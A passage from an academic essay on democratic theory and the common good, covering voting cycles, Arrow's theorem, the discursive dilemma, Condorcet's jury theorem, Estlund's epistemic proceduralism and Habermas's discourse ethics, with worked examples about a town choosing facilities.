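Experts were on both sides of the detention case. Courts had to obtain reports from two experts before they could order retrospective detention, so the law that Blum wants experts to criticise already relied on expert judgement. The constitutional judges who upheld M.'s detention in 2004 had consulted psychiatrists and accepted that forensic psychiatry had improved and could make fairly reliable predictions about some offenders. Alex contrasts this view with the follow-up studies, which suggest that experts still greatly overestimate the danger. A majority can choose the experts who agree with it if parliament decides which ones to believe, but if the experts choose one another, citizens lose control over standards that limit what they may decide.

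Lawmakers can also borrow an expert concept and change its meaning. After the Strasbourg judgment, the German rules made some forms of detention depend on a "mental disorder". Brettel, a professor of criminal law and criminology, argues that lawmakers and courts had to detach this term from its psychiatric meaning, because only some of the people they wanted to detain had a disorder in the usual sense. He also warns that assessors can reason in a circle, inferring a severe disorder because someone seems highly dangerous and then treating the disorder as the cause of the danger.

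The best reply distinguishes two meanings of "determine", deciding and finding out. If experts decide what the standards are, whoever appoints the experts controls the common good. But Blum calls the standards objective, so he should say only that experts find out whether a law meets them. Lead is poisonous whichever engineer the council hires. If the council hires a flatterer, it gets a false report about the water. The choice of experts still matters a great deal, but the problem becomes how to detect mistakes. Parliament can require experts to publish their data, allow opponents to bring their own, and pay for repeated studies.

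The Bochum project shows how such checks can work. Its first round covered 77 people who had been free for an average of 33 months. The researchers expected critics to call this too short, so they planned from the start to consult the register again. They later added people released up to the end of 2009.

Checks like these take time. The German studies that Blum cites appeared four and six years after the 2004 vote. Legislators could have consulted the older American research, but psychiatrists could answer that their methods had improved since then. By Blum's definition, the law failed to serve the common good from the day it passed, although its supporters may have been unable to know this for certain when they voted.

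The definition also doesn't settle what should happen once experts have found the mistake. The philosopher David Estlund has asked why knowing better should give anyone the right to rule, and we can ask the same about the right to overrule citizens' decisions. When a law fails condition (b), it may still be unclear whether judges should strike it down or leave it for parliament to repeal.

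## Do fair voting procedures give one answer?

Blum's qualified proceduralism and traditional proceduralism both assume that a fair procedure can turn what citizens say they want into a decision. Majority rule can do this when there are two options and no tie. With three options it may fail, even if every voter is well informed and has an equal vote.

### A library, a clinic and a park

Suppose a town can afford one new facility, and its 90 residents fall into three equal groups.

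| | Group 1 (30) | Group 2 (30) | Group 3 (30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | Library | Clinic | Park |
| Second choice | Clinic | Park | Library |
| Third choice | Park | Library | Clinic |

The library beats the clinic by 60 votes to 30, because groups 1 and 3 prefer it. The clinic beats the park by the same margin, and the park beats the library. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle, even though each resident's ranking is coherent. Condorcet discovered this kind of cycle in 1785, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) explains. Whichever facility the council builds, two-thirds of the residents would have preferred the same alternative.

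Councils seldom vote on every pair. More often they vote on two options and then put the winner against the third. If the chair starts with the library against the clinic, the library wins and then loses to the park. If she starts with the clinic against the park, the library wins in the end, and if she starts with the park against the library, the clinic does. The option left out of the first vote always wins, so a chair who knows what the residents want can choose the result. Political scientists call this agenda control. In *Democracy Defended*, the political theorist Gerry Mackie (2003) points out that the voters might not notice the cycle, because the vote that would reveal it never takes place.

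Voters can manipulate the result too. If the first vote is between the library and the clinic, group 1 can foresee that the park, its last choice, will win in the end. Its members can get their second choice, the clinic, by voting for it in the first round, because it will then go on to beat the park.

Blum's procedural standards do not determine which facility should win. All 90 residents took part on equal terms, and the council followed the final vote. Drawing lots for the order of voting would be fair and would give each facility a one-in-three chance. But if the park won, a proceduralist would have to say that it belongs to the common good because of the draw, although the residents' interests supported the library and the clinic just as well.

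### Arrow's theorem

A different voting rule might avoid the problem. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any rule for turning individual rankings into a group ranking could meet five conditions:

- The rule works for any rankings people might have (unrestricted domain).
- It always ranks the options from better to worse, perhaps with ties but never in a cycle (social ordering).
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking puts that option higher (weak Pareto).
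- No single person's preferences prevail every time, whatever everyone else prefers (non-dictatorship).
- The group ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two, and not on where they place a third (independence of irrelevant alternatives).

Arrow proved that when there are more than two options, no rule meets all five conditions. Majority voting on pairs fails the second, as the town's cycle shows. The Borda count, which awards points for each place in a voter's ranking, avoids cycles but fails the fifth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with three voters and four options, where a first place earns four points and a last place earns one. One voter ranks the options A, B, C, D and the other two rank them B, A, C, D, so B beats A by 11 points to 10. If the first voter moves B from second place to last, B falls to 9 points and A wins, although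 no voter has changed how they rank A against B. Critics objected that voters could exploit this, and Borda reportedly replied that he had designed his scheme for honest people.

The theorem implies that no rule can satisfy the five conditions for every possible combination of rankings. It does not imply that every election ends in a cycle or that every collective decision is arbitrary. People can also reasonably reject some of the conditions, which Arrow himself called "value judgments". The most controversial is independence. In the American presidential election of 2000, voters' opinions of Abraham Lincoln were surely irrelevant to whether George W. Bush should rank above Al Gore. But Ralph Nader was on the ballot, and Mackie sees no reason to ignore where voters ranked him.

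Arrow also assumed that voters only rank the options. If they instead grade each option from "excellent" to "terrible", the group can rank the options by their median grades, and this rule satisfies all five conditions once they are reworded to fit grades. Grading helps only if people mean roughly the same thing by the grades. If one resident's "good" could be another's "acceptable", a similar impossibility result applies.

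Another response is to give up social ordering, the requirement that a group rank its options. The economist James Buchanan objected that Arrow had no reason to expect a group to rank options coherently, as a rational person does. Arrow answered that a ranking makes the group's choice independent of the path taken to reach it. A proceduralist should take this answer seriously, because without such independence the common good can depend on what the chair puts to the vote first.

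Proceduralists would also find it hard to give up unrestricted domain. They hold that the common good depends on what citizens turn out to want, so they cannot rule out any combination of preferences in advance. It is easiest for them to give up independence and use something like the Borda count. This avoids cycles, but they then have to explain why the town should use that rule rather than another.

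### Accepting the reasons and rejecting the conclusion

Citizens who deliberate also judge the reasons for a policy, and a group's combined judgments can be inconsistent. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) illustrates this with a court of three judges who must by law hold a defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it.

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
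|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the judges vote only on liability, the defendant wins by two votes to one. If they vote on each premise and apply the law to the results, the defendant loses. Every judge has reasoned correctly, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. They proved that under a few undemanding conditions, no general method of combining people's judgments, including simple majority voting, can guarantee a consistent result. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List 2002) later showed that a group can avoid the dilemma if its members' judgments have a suitable structure, but a procedure that accepts any combination of opinions cannot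 guarantee that they will.

Voting on the premises can even lead a group to adopt a policy that every member opposes. List and Pettit imagine workers who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Each worker will agree only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. If there are three workers and each doubts a different one of these claims, each claim wins a majority even though all three workers oppose the sacrifice.

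Fairness does not settle whether a group should vote on the premises or on the conclusion, because everyone has an equal say either way. A proceduralist who starts from subjectivism has reason to prefer voting on the conclusion, since it is hard to see how a policy that nobody values could be good for the group. A proceduralist who thinks citizens owe one another reasons may prefer voting on the premises, so that the group can justify what it does.

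Legislatures can face the same problem over several months. List and Pettit describe a political party that votes to cut taxes in January and to spend more on defence in June, then must decide in September whether to cut spending elsewhere. If the party also wants a balanced budget, different majorities could support the first two policies and reject the cuts needed to pay for them. This is awkward for Blum's proceduralist, who identifies the common good with the whole output of the political system, because the party could not carry out all three decisions and still balance the budget.

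### How often do cycles happen?

In *Liberalism against Populism* (1982), the American political scientist William Riker drew on Arrow's work to argue that the outcomes of democratic voting are arbitrary and meaningless. He reasoned that different fair rules can pick different winners from the same preferences, that agenda-setters and strategic voters can change the result, and that observers cannot infer from the result what people really wanted. Riker therefore rejected "populism", his name for any theory that links policy systematically to the will of the citizens. He thought elections were worth having only because they let voters remove officials.

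Riker assumed that for populists the vote defines the will of the people. In *The Reception of Social Choice Theory by Democratic Theory*, Mackie (2009) reports that Jules Coleman and John Ferejohn rejected this assumption, because a populist can treat a vote as fallible evidence of that will. Joshua Cohen added that he could think of no theorist who held the view Riker attacked. But the proceduralist whom Blum reconstructs holds a very similar view, and so cannot defend voting as fallible evidence of the people's will.

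Mackie's own reply is that real cycles are rare. Researchers used to estimate their frequency by assuming that voters were equally likely to hold every possible ranking. That assumption makes cycles as probable as they can be, and if it is even slightly off, the probability falls as the number of voters grows. Actual citizens share a world and many concerns, so their rankings tend to be related. Studies of voters' preferences up to 2009 found that cycles were absent or trivial. Mackie also re-examined the published claims about cycles in legislatures. *Other cycles debunked* discusses one of these claims, about a choice among a sales tax, an income tax and an excise tax in the US House of Representatives in 1932. According to his chapter *New dimensions*, Riker first said that cycles were common but rarely detected, and later conceded that they were quite rare unless someone contrived them.

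This is good evidence about large elections, but it is less reassuring about groups dividing a sum of money. Suppose our three groups must share £90,000 by majority vote. A plan that gives them £50,000, £40,000 and £0 loses to one that gives them £0, £50,000 and £40,000, because groups 2 and 3 both gain. That plan loses to £40,000, £0 and £50,000, which loses to the first plan, completing a cycle. Even an equal division loses to a plan that splits everything between two groups. Mackie accepts that theory predicts instability in such cases, but notes that some legislatures settle them by giving everyone a share, perhaps because members care about fairness. Cycles are therefore a greater threat to a distributive conception of the common good, on which citizens press competing claims, than to a communal one.

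*Why Arrow's Theorem Matters for Political Theory* argues that the rarity of cycles does not answer Riker, even if cycles never occur. It also does not answer the objection to proceduralism. If adequate procedures *necessarily* produce the common good, they do so even in an unusual town, where the chair would determine the common good by choosing which vote to hold first.

### Does deliberation help?

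Cycles cannot arise if an odd number of voters have single-peaked preferences, meaning that the options can be placed along one common line and each voter likes an option less the further it is from her favourite. Suppose the town has decided on a park and is choosing between a small, a medium and a large one. Residents who most want a small park will probably put the medium one second, and so will those who most want a large park. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that, with such preferences, the median voter's favourite beats every other option. The median voter is the one in the middle when voters are ordered by their favourites.

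Morreau (2014), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, leaves it as an exercise to check that the rankings in a three-way cycle don't fit any such line. If three options lie on a line, nobody with single-peaked preferences ranks the middle one last. In the town's cycle, each facility is some group's last choice, so none can go in the middle.

*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) tests whether discussion brings people's rankings closer to a common line. It covers thirteen issues in nine Deliberative Polls from the United States, Britain and Australia. In each poll, organisers interviewed a random sample of the public, sent them balanced briefing materials and invited them to a weekend of discussion. Participants met in small groups with neutral moderators, questioned panels of experts and policymakers, and then answered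 the original questions again.

The researchers measured the largest share of participants whose rankings fitted any one line, so a score of 1 would mean that everyone's did.

| Public attention before the poll | Issues | Average score before | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7 | 0.486 | +0.141 |
| Moderate | 3 | 0.308 | +0.116 |
| High | 3 | 0.751 | −0.006 |

The largest rise, from 0.515 to 0.803, came when residents of the New Haven area in Connecticut discussed how far their towns should share property-tax revenue. The options had a natural order, from full local control to compulsory sharing. Half of the participants discussed revenue sharing before they discussed the local airport, and half discussed it afterward. In both groups, all or most of the rise came around the time they discussed revenue sharing, so the discussion probably caused it.

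Participants' first choices became more concentrated for only four of the thirteen issues, but participants did seem to agree more about what was in dispute. This effect was stronger among people who knew more at the end of the weekend. In the ten cases with enough factual questions to test this, such agreement rose by an average of 0.147 for the better-informed half and 0.052 for the rest.

These results support the claim that deliberation makes cycles less likely, at least on issues that have had little public attention. They do not show that deliberation can get a group out of a cycle, because on all thirteen issues some option already beat or tied with every other in pairwise votes before the participants met. On eight issues, deliberation changed which option that was. In the Australian poll about the head of state, for example, a republic with a directly elected president won before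 deliberation, and a republic with a president appointed by parliament won afterwards. A proceduralist who wants a single answer therefore also has to say how much discussion a fair procedure requires.

### Choosing among fair rules

Fair rules can disagree even without a cycle. The next table adapts one of Mackie's examples to a town of 100 residents.

| | 40 residents | 35 residents | 25 residents |
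|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | Library | Park | Clinic |
| Second choice | Clinic | Clinic | Park |
| Third choice | Park | Library | Library |

If the option with the most first choices wins, the town builds the library. If the two leading options go to a run-off, the park beats the library by 60 to 40. If the town compares every pair, the clinic beats the library by 60 to 40 and the park by 65 to 35. The Borda count also selects the clinic. All of these rules treat every resident's ballot equally.

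A proceduralist can answer that any outcome of any fair rule is acceptable. The result of a series of fair bets isn't settled beforehand either, and people accept it even though a different fair game would have made someone else rich. The common good is then whatever the town's actual rule produces, as long as nobody chose the rule to get that result.

This is a good reason for residents to accept the decision, but it does not fit well with the claim that citizens define the common good through their interests. Here the winner changes with the voting rule while residents' interests stay the same, so those interests alone do not determine the common good. Rawls cautiously describes the result of a fair gamble as at least not unfair. This suggests a weaker claim, that the town may build any of the three facilities without wronging anyone, but its choice does not make the other two worse for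 the community.

The town could vote on which rule to use, but this may only repeat the problem. Suppose residents judge each rule by the facility it would give them. Forty will favour counting first choices, 35 the run-off and 25 comparing every pair, and their second and third choices will follow the same pattern as before. Whichever of the three rules they use to decide this vote will then win it.

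Mackie proposes two standards for choosing a voting rule. The rule should give every person's view the same weight (equality), and it should pick an option as close as practicable to what the largest number of people would choose (centrality). He suggests that people would want both if they did not know which voter they would be. In this example, centrality favours the clinic, which everyone ranks first or second.

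However, a proceduralist who adopts centrality changes the role of voting. Anyone who knows the residents' preferences can work out how central an option is without knowing how the town chose it. Voting is then more like Rawls's criminal trial, which has a standard for the correct outcome independent of the procedure, than like his fair bets, which have none.

Centrality can also leave the choice open. Mackie describes a case in which 51 of 100 voters rank one option first and the other 49 rank it last, while everyone ranks another option either first or second. Pairwise voting selects the first option and the Borda count selects the other. A town choosing between these rules has to decide whether a bare majority should get its favourite or the council should build something that nobody ranks last, and the requirement to count everyone equally does not settle which.

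## Are democratic decisions likely to find the common good?

By Mackie's standard of centrality, the town has a best option before anyone votes, but which option is best still depends on residents' preferences. Many democrats think the common good is independent of the vote in a stronger sense. They think the clinic could be better for the town even if most residents prefer the park, and that voting is a fallible way of finding out which is better. This view explains how residents could vote fairly for a river wall and be wrong. It also means the case for democracy depends partly on how often voters are right.

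### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet published the best-known argument that large groups of voters are usually right in 1785. Suppose a group chooses by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. Condorcet's theorem assumes that each voter has the same probability *p* of choosing correctly, and that *p* is greater than ½. It also assumes that the voters are independent, so that learning that one of them is right tells us nothing about whether another is. If the number of voters *n* is odd, the probability that the majority is right is

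P(n) = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, with k running from (n + 1)/2 to n.

Here *k* is the number of voters who are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from *n*. The formula adds the probabilities of every possible majority for the correct option. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, this total rises and approaches 1 as the group grows.

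If three voters are each right with probability 0.6, independently of one another, the probability that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, and the probability that all three are right is 0.6³ = 0.216. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.648. With 101 such voters, the probability is about 0.98. Adding voters helps for the same reason that more tosses of a coin weighted towards heads make it more likely that most tosses land heads.

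A large electorate magnifies its members' tendency to be right or wrong. If each voter independently has a 0.4 probability of being right, a majority vote among three voters reaches the correct decision with probability 0.352, and one among 101 voters does so with probability of about 0.02.

If each voter is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong, the group must also be very large for its majority to be reliable. Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, illustrates the theorem with 1,000 people who each have a 51% chance of being right, and calls their majority almost certain to be right. But the formula gives that majority only about a 73% chance, and it takes about 10,000 such voters to reach 98%.

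### When everyone relies on the same report

Secret ballots stop voters from copying one another, but they don't guarantee independence, because voters may have read the same newspaper. Suppose that before the vote on the river wall, every resident reads the same report on the causes of flooding. Such reports are accurate three times out of four. Each resident votes correctly with probability 0.7 if the report is accurate and 0.3 if it is misleading. Each resident is still right with probability 0.6 overall, since 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.6.

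With three voters this makes little difference, because the majority is right with probability 0.642 instead of 0.648. But with 101 voters the probability is about 0.75 instead of 0.98, and adding another million voters would not raise it. When the report is misleading, voters tend to make the same mistake, so adding more of them makes the wrong result more likely.

We could restore independence by looking only at the cases in which the report is misleading. Once we know the report is misleading, learning that one resident is wrong doesn't help us predict whether the next one is. But then each resident is right with probability 0.3, which violates the assumption that voters do better than chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a fundamental tension between the theorem's two assumptions, and concludes that even an enormous group can be no more reliable than the evidence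 its members share.

When residents deliberate, they share what they know, so each judges on a wider range of evidence. But they also come to rely on the same evidence. Deliberation therefore helps if someone in the room knows about the drains, but does harm if the most persuasive speaker is wrong.

### Are voters better than a coin?

Estlund argues that a person can easily be "dumber than a coin flip", because people have systematic views, and a bad system can make them wrong about a whole class of questions. If most voters are racist, for example, their decisions on matters involving race could well be worse than chance. He adds that the theorem concerns two options, whereas politics often offers more. Even if voters choose well between the final two, the best option may not be one of them.

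Hawthorne develops versions of the theorem in which a majority becomes highly reliable even if some voters are no better than chance, as long as voters are moderately competent on average at comparing pairs of policies. But when competence varies, adding voters can make a group less reliable. An expert who is right with probability 0.9 does better alone than with two colleagues whose accuracy is 0.6, since a majority of the three is right with probability 0.79. It would take about 40 independent voters with an accuracy of 0.6 to match her. The theorem therefore supports democracy over expert rule only if there are enough independent voters, and few voters are independent because they share information.

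### Landemore on cognitive diversity

In *Democratic Reason*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore argues that groups also benefit from differences in how their members think. According to *Epistemic Democracy and Sortition* (2014), a review of the book, she draws on the jury theorem and on more recent results such as the Diversity Prediction Theorem. The latter states that the squared error of a group's average numerical estimate equals the average squared error of its members' estimates minus the variance of those estimates, which measures how much they differ.

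Suppose a flood will reach four metres and three residents predict one, two and six metres. Their average is three metres, which is closer than any of their own predictions. The group's squared error is 1, which equals the average squared error of the individual predictions, (9 + 4 + 4)/3 ≈ 5.7, minus their variance, (4 + 1 + 9)/3 ≈ 4.7. For any given level of individual error, a more varied group therefore makes a better collective estimate. Landemore concludes that including many people is a good way to get decisions right, because a large and varied public will have perspectives that a few similar experts lack. For example, a street cleaner may know which drains overflow when the hydrologists have studied only the river.

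The qualification "for any given level of individual error" matters because adding diversity can also increase individual error. If a fourth resident predicts 15 metres, the variance rises to 30.5, but the group's average moves to six metres, twice as far from the truth as before. Diversity helps when people who think differently also know something about the question, and the review notes that Landemore assumes good faith and better-than-random judgment on average.

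A more basic criticism is that political questions may have no correct answers for a crowd to find. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Russell Muirhead's critique of Landemore as an example. There is a fact about how high the river will rise, but perhaps none about whether a town ought to prefer a clinic to a library. The encyclopedia replies that jury theorems do not require moral facts that exist apart from human beings. A socially constructed standard is enough, provided it exists before the decision. Someone who thinks the common good depends on values the residents already share can give this reply, but a traditional proceduralist cannot, because proceduralists of that kind hold that there is no correct answer until the residents have voted.

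Voters must also be answering the same question. If some vote in the communal spirit and others in the distributive one, the total is poor evidence about either question.

### Why fairness is not enough

Estlund defends a less ambitious view, which he calls epistemic proceduralism. On this view, democratic decisions bind citizens partly because the procedure tends to find correct answers, though it need not do so very often. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he begins by asking why, if fairness is what makes democracy valuable, we should hold elections rather than flip a coin between the candidates. A coin flip would cost much less, and it would be fair because no citizen would have more influence over the outcome than any other. Almost nobody would accept government by coin flip, and he infers that we want a procedure that applies intelligence to the question.

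A proceduralist can answer that a vote, unlike a coin flip, responds to what people want, as Blum's functional standards require. But for Estlund, requiring decisions to match people's interests sets a standard for outcomes that goes beyond the value of the procedure. We could check for this match without knowing whether anyone had voted.

Another answer is that public debate shows respect for people by hearing their views. Estlund asks us to imagine a debate whose results are no better than a random draw, and doubts that much of value would be left. He also imagines citizens throwing darts at a board that lists the options. A darts contest can be as fair as a contest in persuasion, so fairness can't be why we prefer persuasion. Presumably we prefer it because good reasons influence what people find persuasive. This is a strong argument against relying on fairness alone. It is weaker against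 the view that citizens are entitled to a hearing whether or not it improves the result, as a patient may be entitled to discuss an operation that the surgeon already understands perfectly.

### Why knowing better does not entitle anyone to rule

Estlund argues that being more likely to make correct political decisions does not by itself give someone the authority to make them. He accepts that some decisions are better than others and that some people know better than others which these are. But he asks the would-be ruler, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He calls the inference from expertise to authority the "expert/boss fallacy".

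His argument also assumes that a justification for coercing people must be acceptable to all of them, except those whose objections we may disregard, such as people who think their race should rule. Even if the pope knew God's will, atheists could reasonably doubt that he did, so Catholic doctrine would not justify coercing them. Rule by experts faces the same problem, because citizens can reasonably disagree about who the experts are. Democracy avoids it because it does not rank citizens by wisdom.

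John Stuart Mill's proposal to give extra votes to educated people is harder to reject, because everyone would still have at least one vote and it is difficult to deny that a good education helps people govern well. Estlund replies that educating everyone may improve government even if giving educated people more votes does not. Universities have long admitted people of some classes, races and religions more readily than others. A citizen can therefore reasonably suspect that graduates as a group have biases that outweigh the benefits of their education, even if nobody can prove it.

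Estlund claims only that democracy does better than chance and is the best, or nearly the best, of the procedures that can be justified in an acceptable way. He grants that it may not make better decisions than a council of experts would, and this argument does not show that it does. He therefore gives up some accuracy for the sake of acceptable justification, and someone who expects experts to prevent many deaths may think he gives up too much.

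### How a decision can bind and still be mistaken

Rousseau thought that an outvoted citizen should change her mind. She should conclude, "this proves merely that I was in error." Estlund thinks this demands too much. In his example, each card in a deck of 1,000 states a moral claim, and we know that 999 of the claims are true. We draw one that says physician-assisted suicide is sometimes permissible. We have excellent evidence that the claim is true but no idea why, and he thinks it makes sense to hesitate before adopting it as our own moral judgment. He admits that this is puzzling, since we would defer to a physicist in a similar position.

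Epistemic proceduralism does not require such deference. Estlund compares a democratic decision to the verdict of a jury. If a properly conducted trial ends in acquittal, a neighbour who is sure the defendant is guilty may go on believing it, but he may not punish the defendant himself. The verdict binds him even if it is wrong, but it would not bind him if the court had drawn it from a hat, so its force depends on the general reliability of trials. Similarly, a citizen may owe a tax somewhat higher than justice allows if a well-functioning democracy imposed it after hearing her objections. Estlund accepts that some laws are too unjust to bind anyone, but he does not try to say where that limit lies.

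Reliability alone does not explain why the citizen must obey. Estlund adds that if someone had asked her to accept the system's authority, it would have been wrong for her to refuse, because everyone has a duty to help provide just institutions. He then argues that nobody can escape an obligation by wrongly refusing to accept it, so she has the same duty as if she had agreed. He calls this "normative consent". This step is controversial because wrongful refusals usually count. If I wrongly refuse to lend you my car, you still may not take it. He replies that taking the car interferes with my property, whereas authority only places me under a duty. But states also fine and imprison people who disobey, and that interference needs its own justification.

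Epistemic proceduralism can therefore handle the problem of error. Residents may have been obliged to pay for the river wall even though it did nothing for the common good. But it abandons the thesis that the outputs of fair procedures *are* the common good, and keeps only the claim that people should usually comply with those outputs.

### Peter's pure epistemic proceduralism

Fabienne Peter thinks epistemic democrats don't need a standard of correctness independent of the procedure. On her view, which she calls pure epistemic proceduralism, a decision is legitimate if it results from deliberation that is politically and epistemically fair. Political fairness concerns people's power in the process, and epistemic fairness concerns how they take part in forming and criticising one another's beliefs. Suppose a council gives disabled residents votes but dismisses their reports about the library's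 steps. We can criticise the council for this without knowing which library plan is best.

But Peter's view has trouble explaining why the council should listen to evidence in particular. Estlund discusses a similar view, without naming her, that deliberation is valuable because it involves recognising good reasons, whether or not it improves decisions. He argues that if some reasons are better than others, they must be better by a standard that the procedure did not create. He accepts that understanding reasons has some value in itself, as when pupils plan their school dance and learn from arguing about it, but he doubts that this is enough to justify making a society's laws that way.

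Peter can reply that dismissing the disabled residents wrongs them as people who have knowledge to contribute, whatever the council decides. That is plausible, but it wrongs them partly because they know something true about the steps. Her view works best as an account of legitimacy, and it leaves open whether a legitimate decision serves the common good.

### Checking the answers

Testing whether democratic decisions find the common good more often than a coin flip would seems to require knowing the right answers, and citizens disagree about what those are. The rate at which voters agree with one another can show that they are not guessing at random, but not whether they tend towards truth or error. Two independent voters who are each right with probability 0.6 will agree with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, and so will two who are each right with probability 0.4.

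Estlund proposes testing democratic decisions against a short list of "primary bads" that people with very different outlooks could accept: war, famine, economic collapse, political collapse, epidemic and genocide. He counts wars and collapses only when they are not necessary to avoid something worse. If democracies avoid these disasters much more often than chance would predict, he argues, we have some reason to expect them to do better than chance on other questions. Scientists reason similarly when a theory's successful predictions lead them to trust its claims about things they cannot observe.

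He also thinks we can sometimes judge a method without knowing the answers. Students who work together on a biology test will probably do better than any of them would alone, whatever the questions are. But we believe this because we have seen groups do well on tests that somebody could mark. Without such experience, we could not tell whether political discussion corrects errors or spreads them.

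The primary bads are therefore a substantive standard, though a small one, because citizens must agree that famine is bad before they consult any procedure. Estlund does not test how well democracies avoid these bads, and says this would take much more empirical work. A good record would also be hard to interpret, since a country might avoid famine because it is rich. And success at preventing famine is weak evidence that a town will choose well between building a library and a clinic, because people who agree that nobody should starve can still disagree about what would make that choice a good one.

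## Can the common good be reconstructed from what people presuppose when they argue?

Estlund argued, against views like Peter's, that good reasons must be good by a standard the procedure did not create. Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026), a leading social theorist of post-war Germany, looked for that standard in the practice of arguing. He thought that what people presuppose when they argue could help those who disagree about the good life find norms they all ought to accept.

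In *Communicative Ethics*, Habermas (1998) starts from people whose shared morality has broken down. They still argue about right and wrong as if their disputes had answers, but they no longer share the religious or traditional beliefs that used to provide those answers. They try to work out a common view of the good life and fail. He assumes that they still want to settle their conflicts by talking rather than by violence or bargaining. They can then rely only on the practice of deliberation itself.

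### What speakers take for granted

Habermas considers four presuppositions of argument the most important:

- Anyone with something relevant to contribute may take part (inclusion).
- Everyone has the same opportunity to contribute (equal voice).
- Participants mean what they say (sincerity).
- Only the better reasons move people to say yes or no (freedom from coercion).

Actual debates seldom meet these conditions, because people lie, interrupt and threaten. Habermas argues that anyone who seriously tries to convince others still has to proceed as if the conditions held. A chairman who wins a unanimous vote by threatening to dismiss dissenters has learned nothing about whether his plan is sound.

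Speakers usually follow such rules without being able to state them, much as they follow the grammar of their own language. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, Habermas modelled his method of reconstruction partly on Noam Chomsky's linguistics, which makes this practical knowledge explicit.

Habermas identifies the rules by looking for performative contradictions, in which what a person says conflicts with what she does in saying it. The standard example is "It is raining but I don't believe it." Both halves could be true, but someone who asserts the first presents herself as believing it, and then denies that she does. A councillor who says "Let me convince you that your objections don't count" contradicts himself in a similar way, because he invites his listener to judge his reasons but refuses to let her judgement matter.

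Karl-Otto Apel, Habermas's colleague, thought that such contradictions could prove a minimal ethics. In a 1973 paper he argued that its norms follow directly from the preconditions of communication. He believed this gave them an "ultimate" justification, because a sceptic who argues against them has to rely on them. Habermas thought the contradictions identified the rules of argument but did not justify them, and that no moral norms followed directly from those rules. He also treated his reconstructions as hypotheses that could turn out to be false. Apel asked what it would mean to falsify the unavoidable presuppositions of argument. This is a good question, because anyone who claimed to have refuted them would have to argue for that claim, and so would rely on them.

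Apel's proof does not work against someone who refuses to argue. A mayor who issues a decree without giving reasons does not contradict herself. The rules of argument might be like the rules of chess, which bind people only while they play. Habermas answers that people cannot give up arguing the way they can give up chess, because every culture has some practice of argument and nothing can replace it. That is plausible for a whole society, but it does not show that the mayor must argue about this particular decree.

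### Three principles and their derivations

By "discourse" Habermas means argument in which people try to reach agreement through reasons alone. He formulates three principles about it.

| Principle | Content | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Discourse principle (D) | A norm is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it in rational discourse. | What it means to justify a norm impartially when people share no view of the good |
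| Universalisation principle (U) | A moral norm is valid if and only if all concerned could freely and jointly accept what its general observance would foreseeably do to each person's interests and values. | (D) together with the presuppositions of argument |
| Principle of democracy | A statute is legitimate only if all citizens can assent to it in a lawmaking process that the law itself establishes. | (D) applied to the form of modern law |

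Under (D), the reasons for a norm have to convince everyone. This kind of agreement differs from a bargain, in which each side can have its own reason for accepting the deal, as when residents put up with noisy lorries in return for free parking.

Habermas later reversed the order of the derivation. In 1983 he tried to derive (U) logically from the rules of discourse and a weak idea of what it means to justify a norm, and then to infer (D). In the 1990s he argued from (D), which he now applied to legal as well as moral norms, to (U).

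The later derivation goes roughly as follows. Because everyone may take part and speak, a proposal that neglects someone's interests will meet that person's objection, so only reasons that give equal weight to everyone's interests can influence the result. Because nobody deceives or coerces anyone, only reasons can decide the matter. And because all participants are trying to reach agreement, they accept a norm jointly or not at all. A norm accepted under these conditions meets (U).

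The first step is the weakest. Imagine a village where everyone, including the servants, sincerely believes that God made the masters' comfort more important than the servants'. They all speak freely and agree on a norm that favours the masters. They have followed all four rules of argument without giving everyone's interests equal weight. Habermas could reply that the servants would reject the norm if the argument went on long enough. But that is a prediction about how argument changes people's beliefs, and the villagers need not presuppose it to argue.

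The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that no critic of Habermas, and none of his followers except possibly William Rehg, thinks the logical derivation of (U) succeeds. Habermas later presented (U) as a hypothesis reached by "abduction", or inference to the best explanation. This failure is less of a problem for the principle of democracy because Habermas derives it without (U).

### A rule about night deliveries

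Suppose a city council is considering a ban on lorry deliveries in the centre between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m. Habermas distinguishes pragmatic, ethical and moral discourse, and the council needs all three.

In pragmatic discourse, people look for suitable means to aims they already have. If the council wants residents to sleep, it has to find out what wakes them, whether quieter vehicles would help, and how much traffic a ban would add to the morning rush. This can produce a definite answer. If tests show that metal trolleys wake people but engines do not, rubber wheels might work better than a ban. But the council cannot learn from the tests how much residents' sleep should matter compared with cheap deliveries.

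In ethical discourse, people ask who they are and how they want to live. Some residents see the centre as a neighbourhood that should be quiet at night. Others are proud of its all-night market and think a silent centre would no longer be their city. They can give each other reasons, and a resident who complained about the market may discover while arguing that she would miss it. But their conclusion holds only for people who share that way of life. A driver who lives in another town need not accept it as an account of how he should live.

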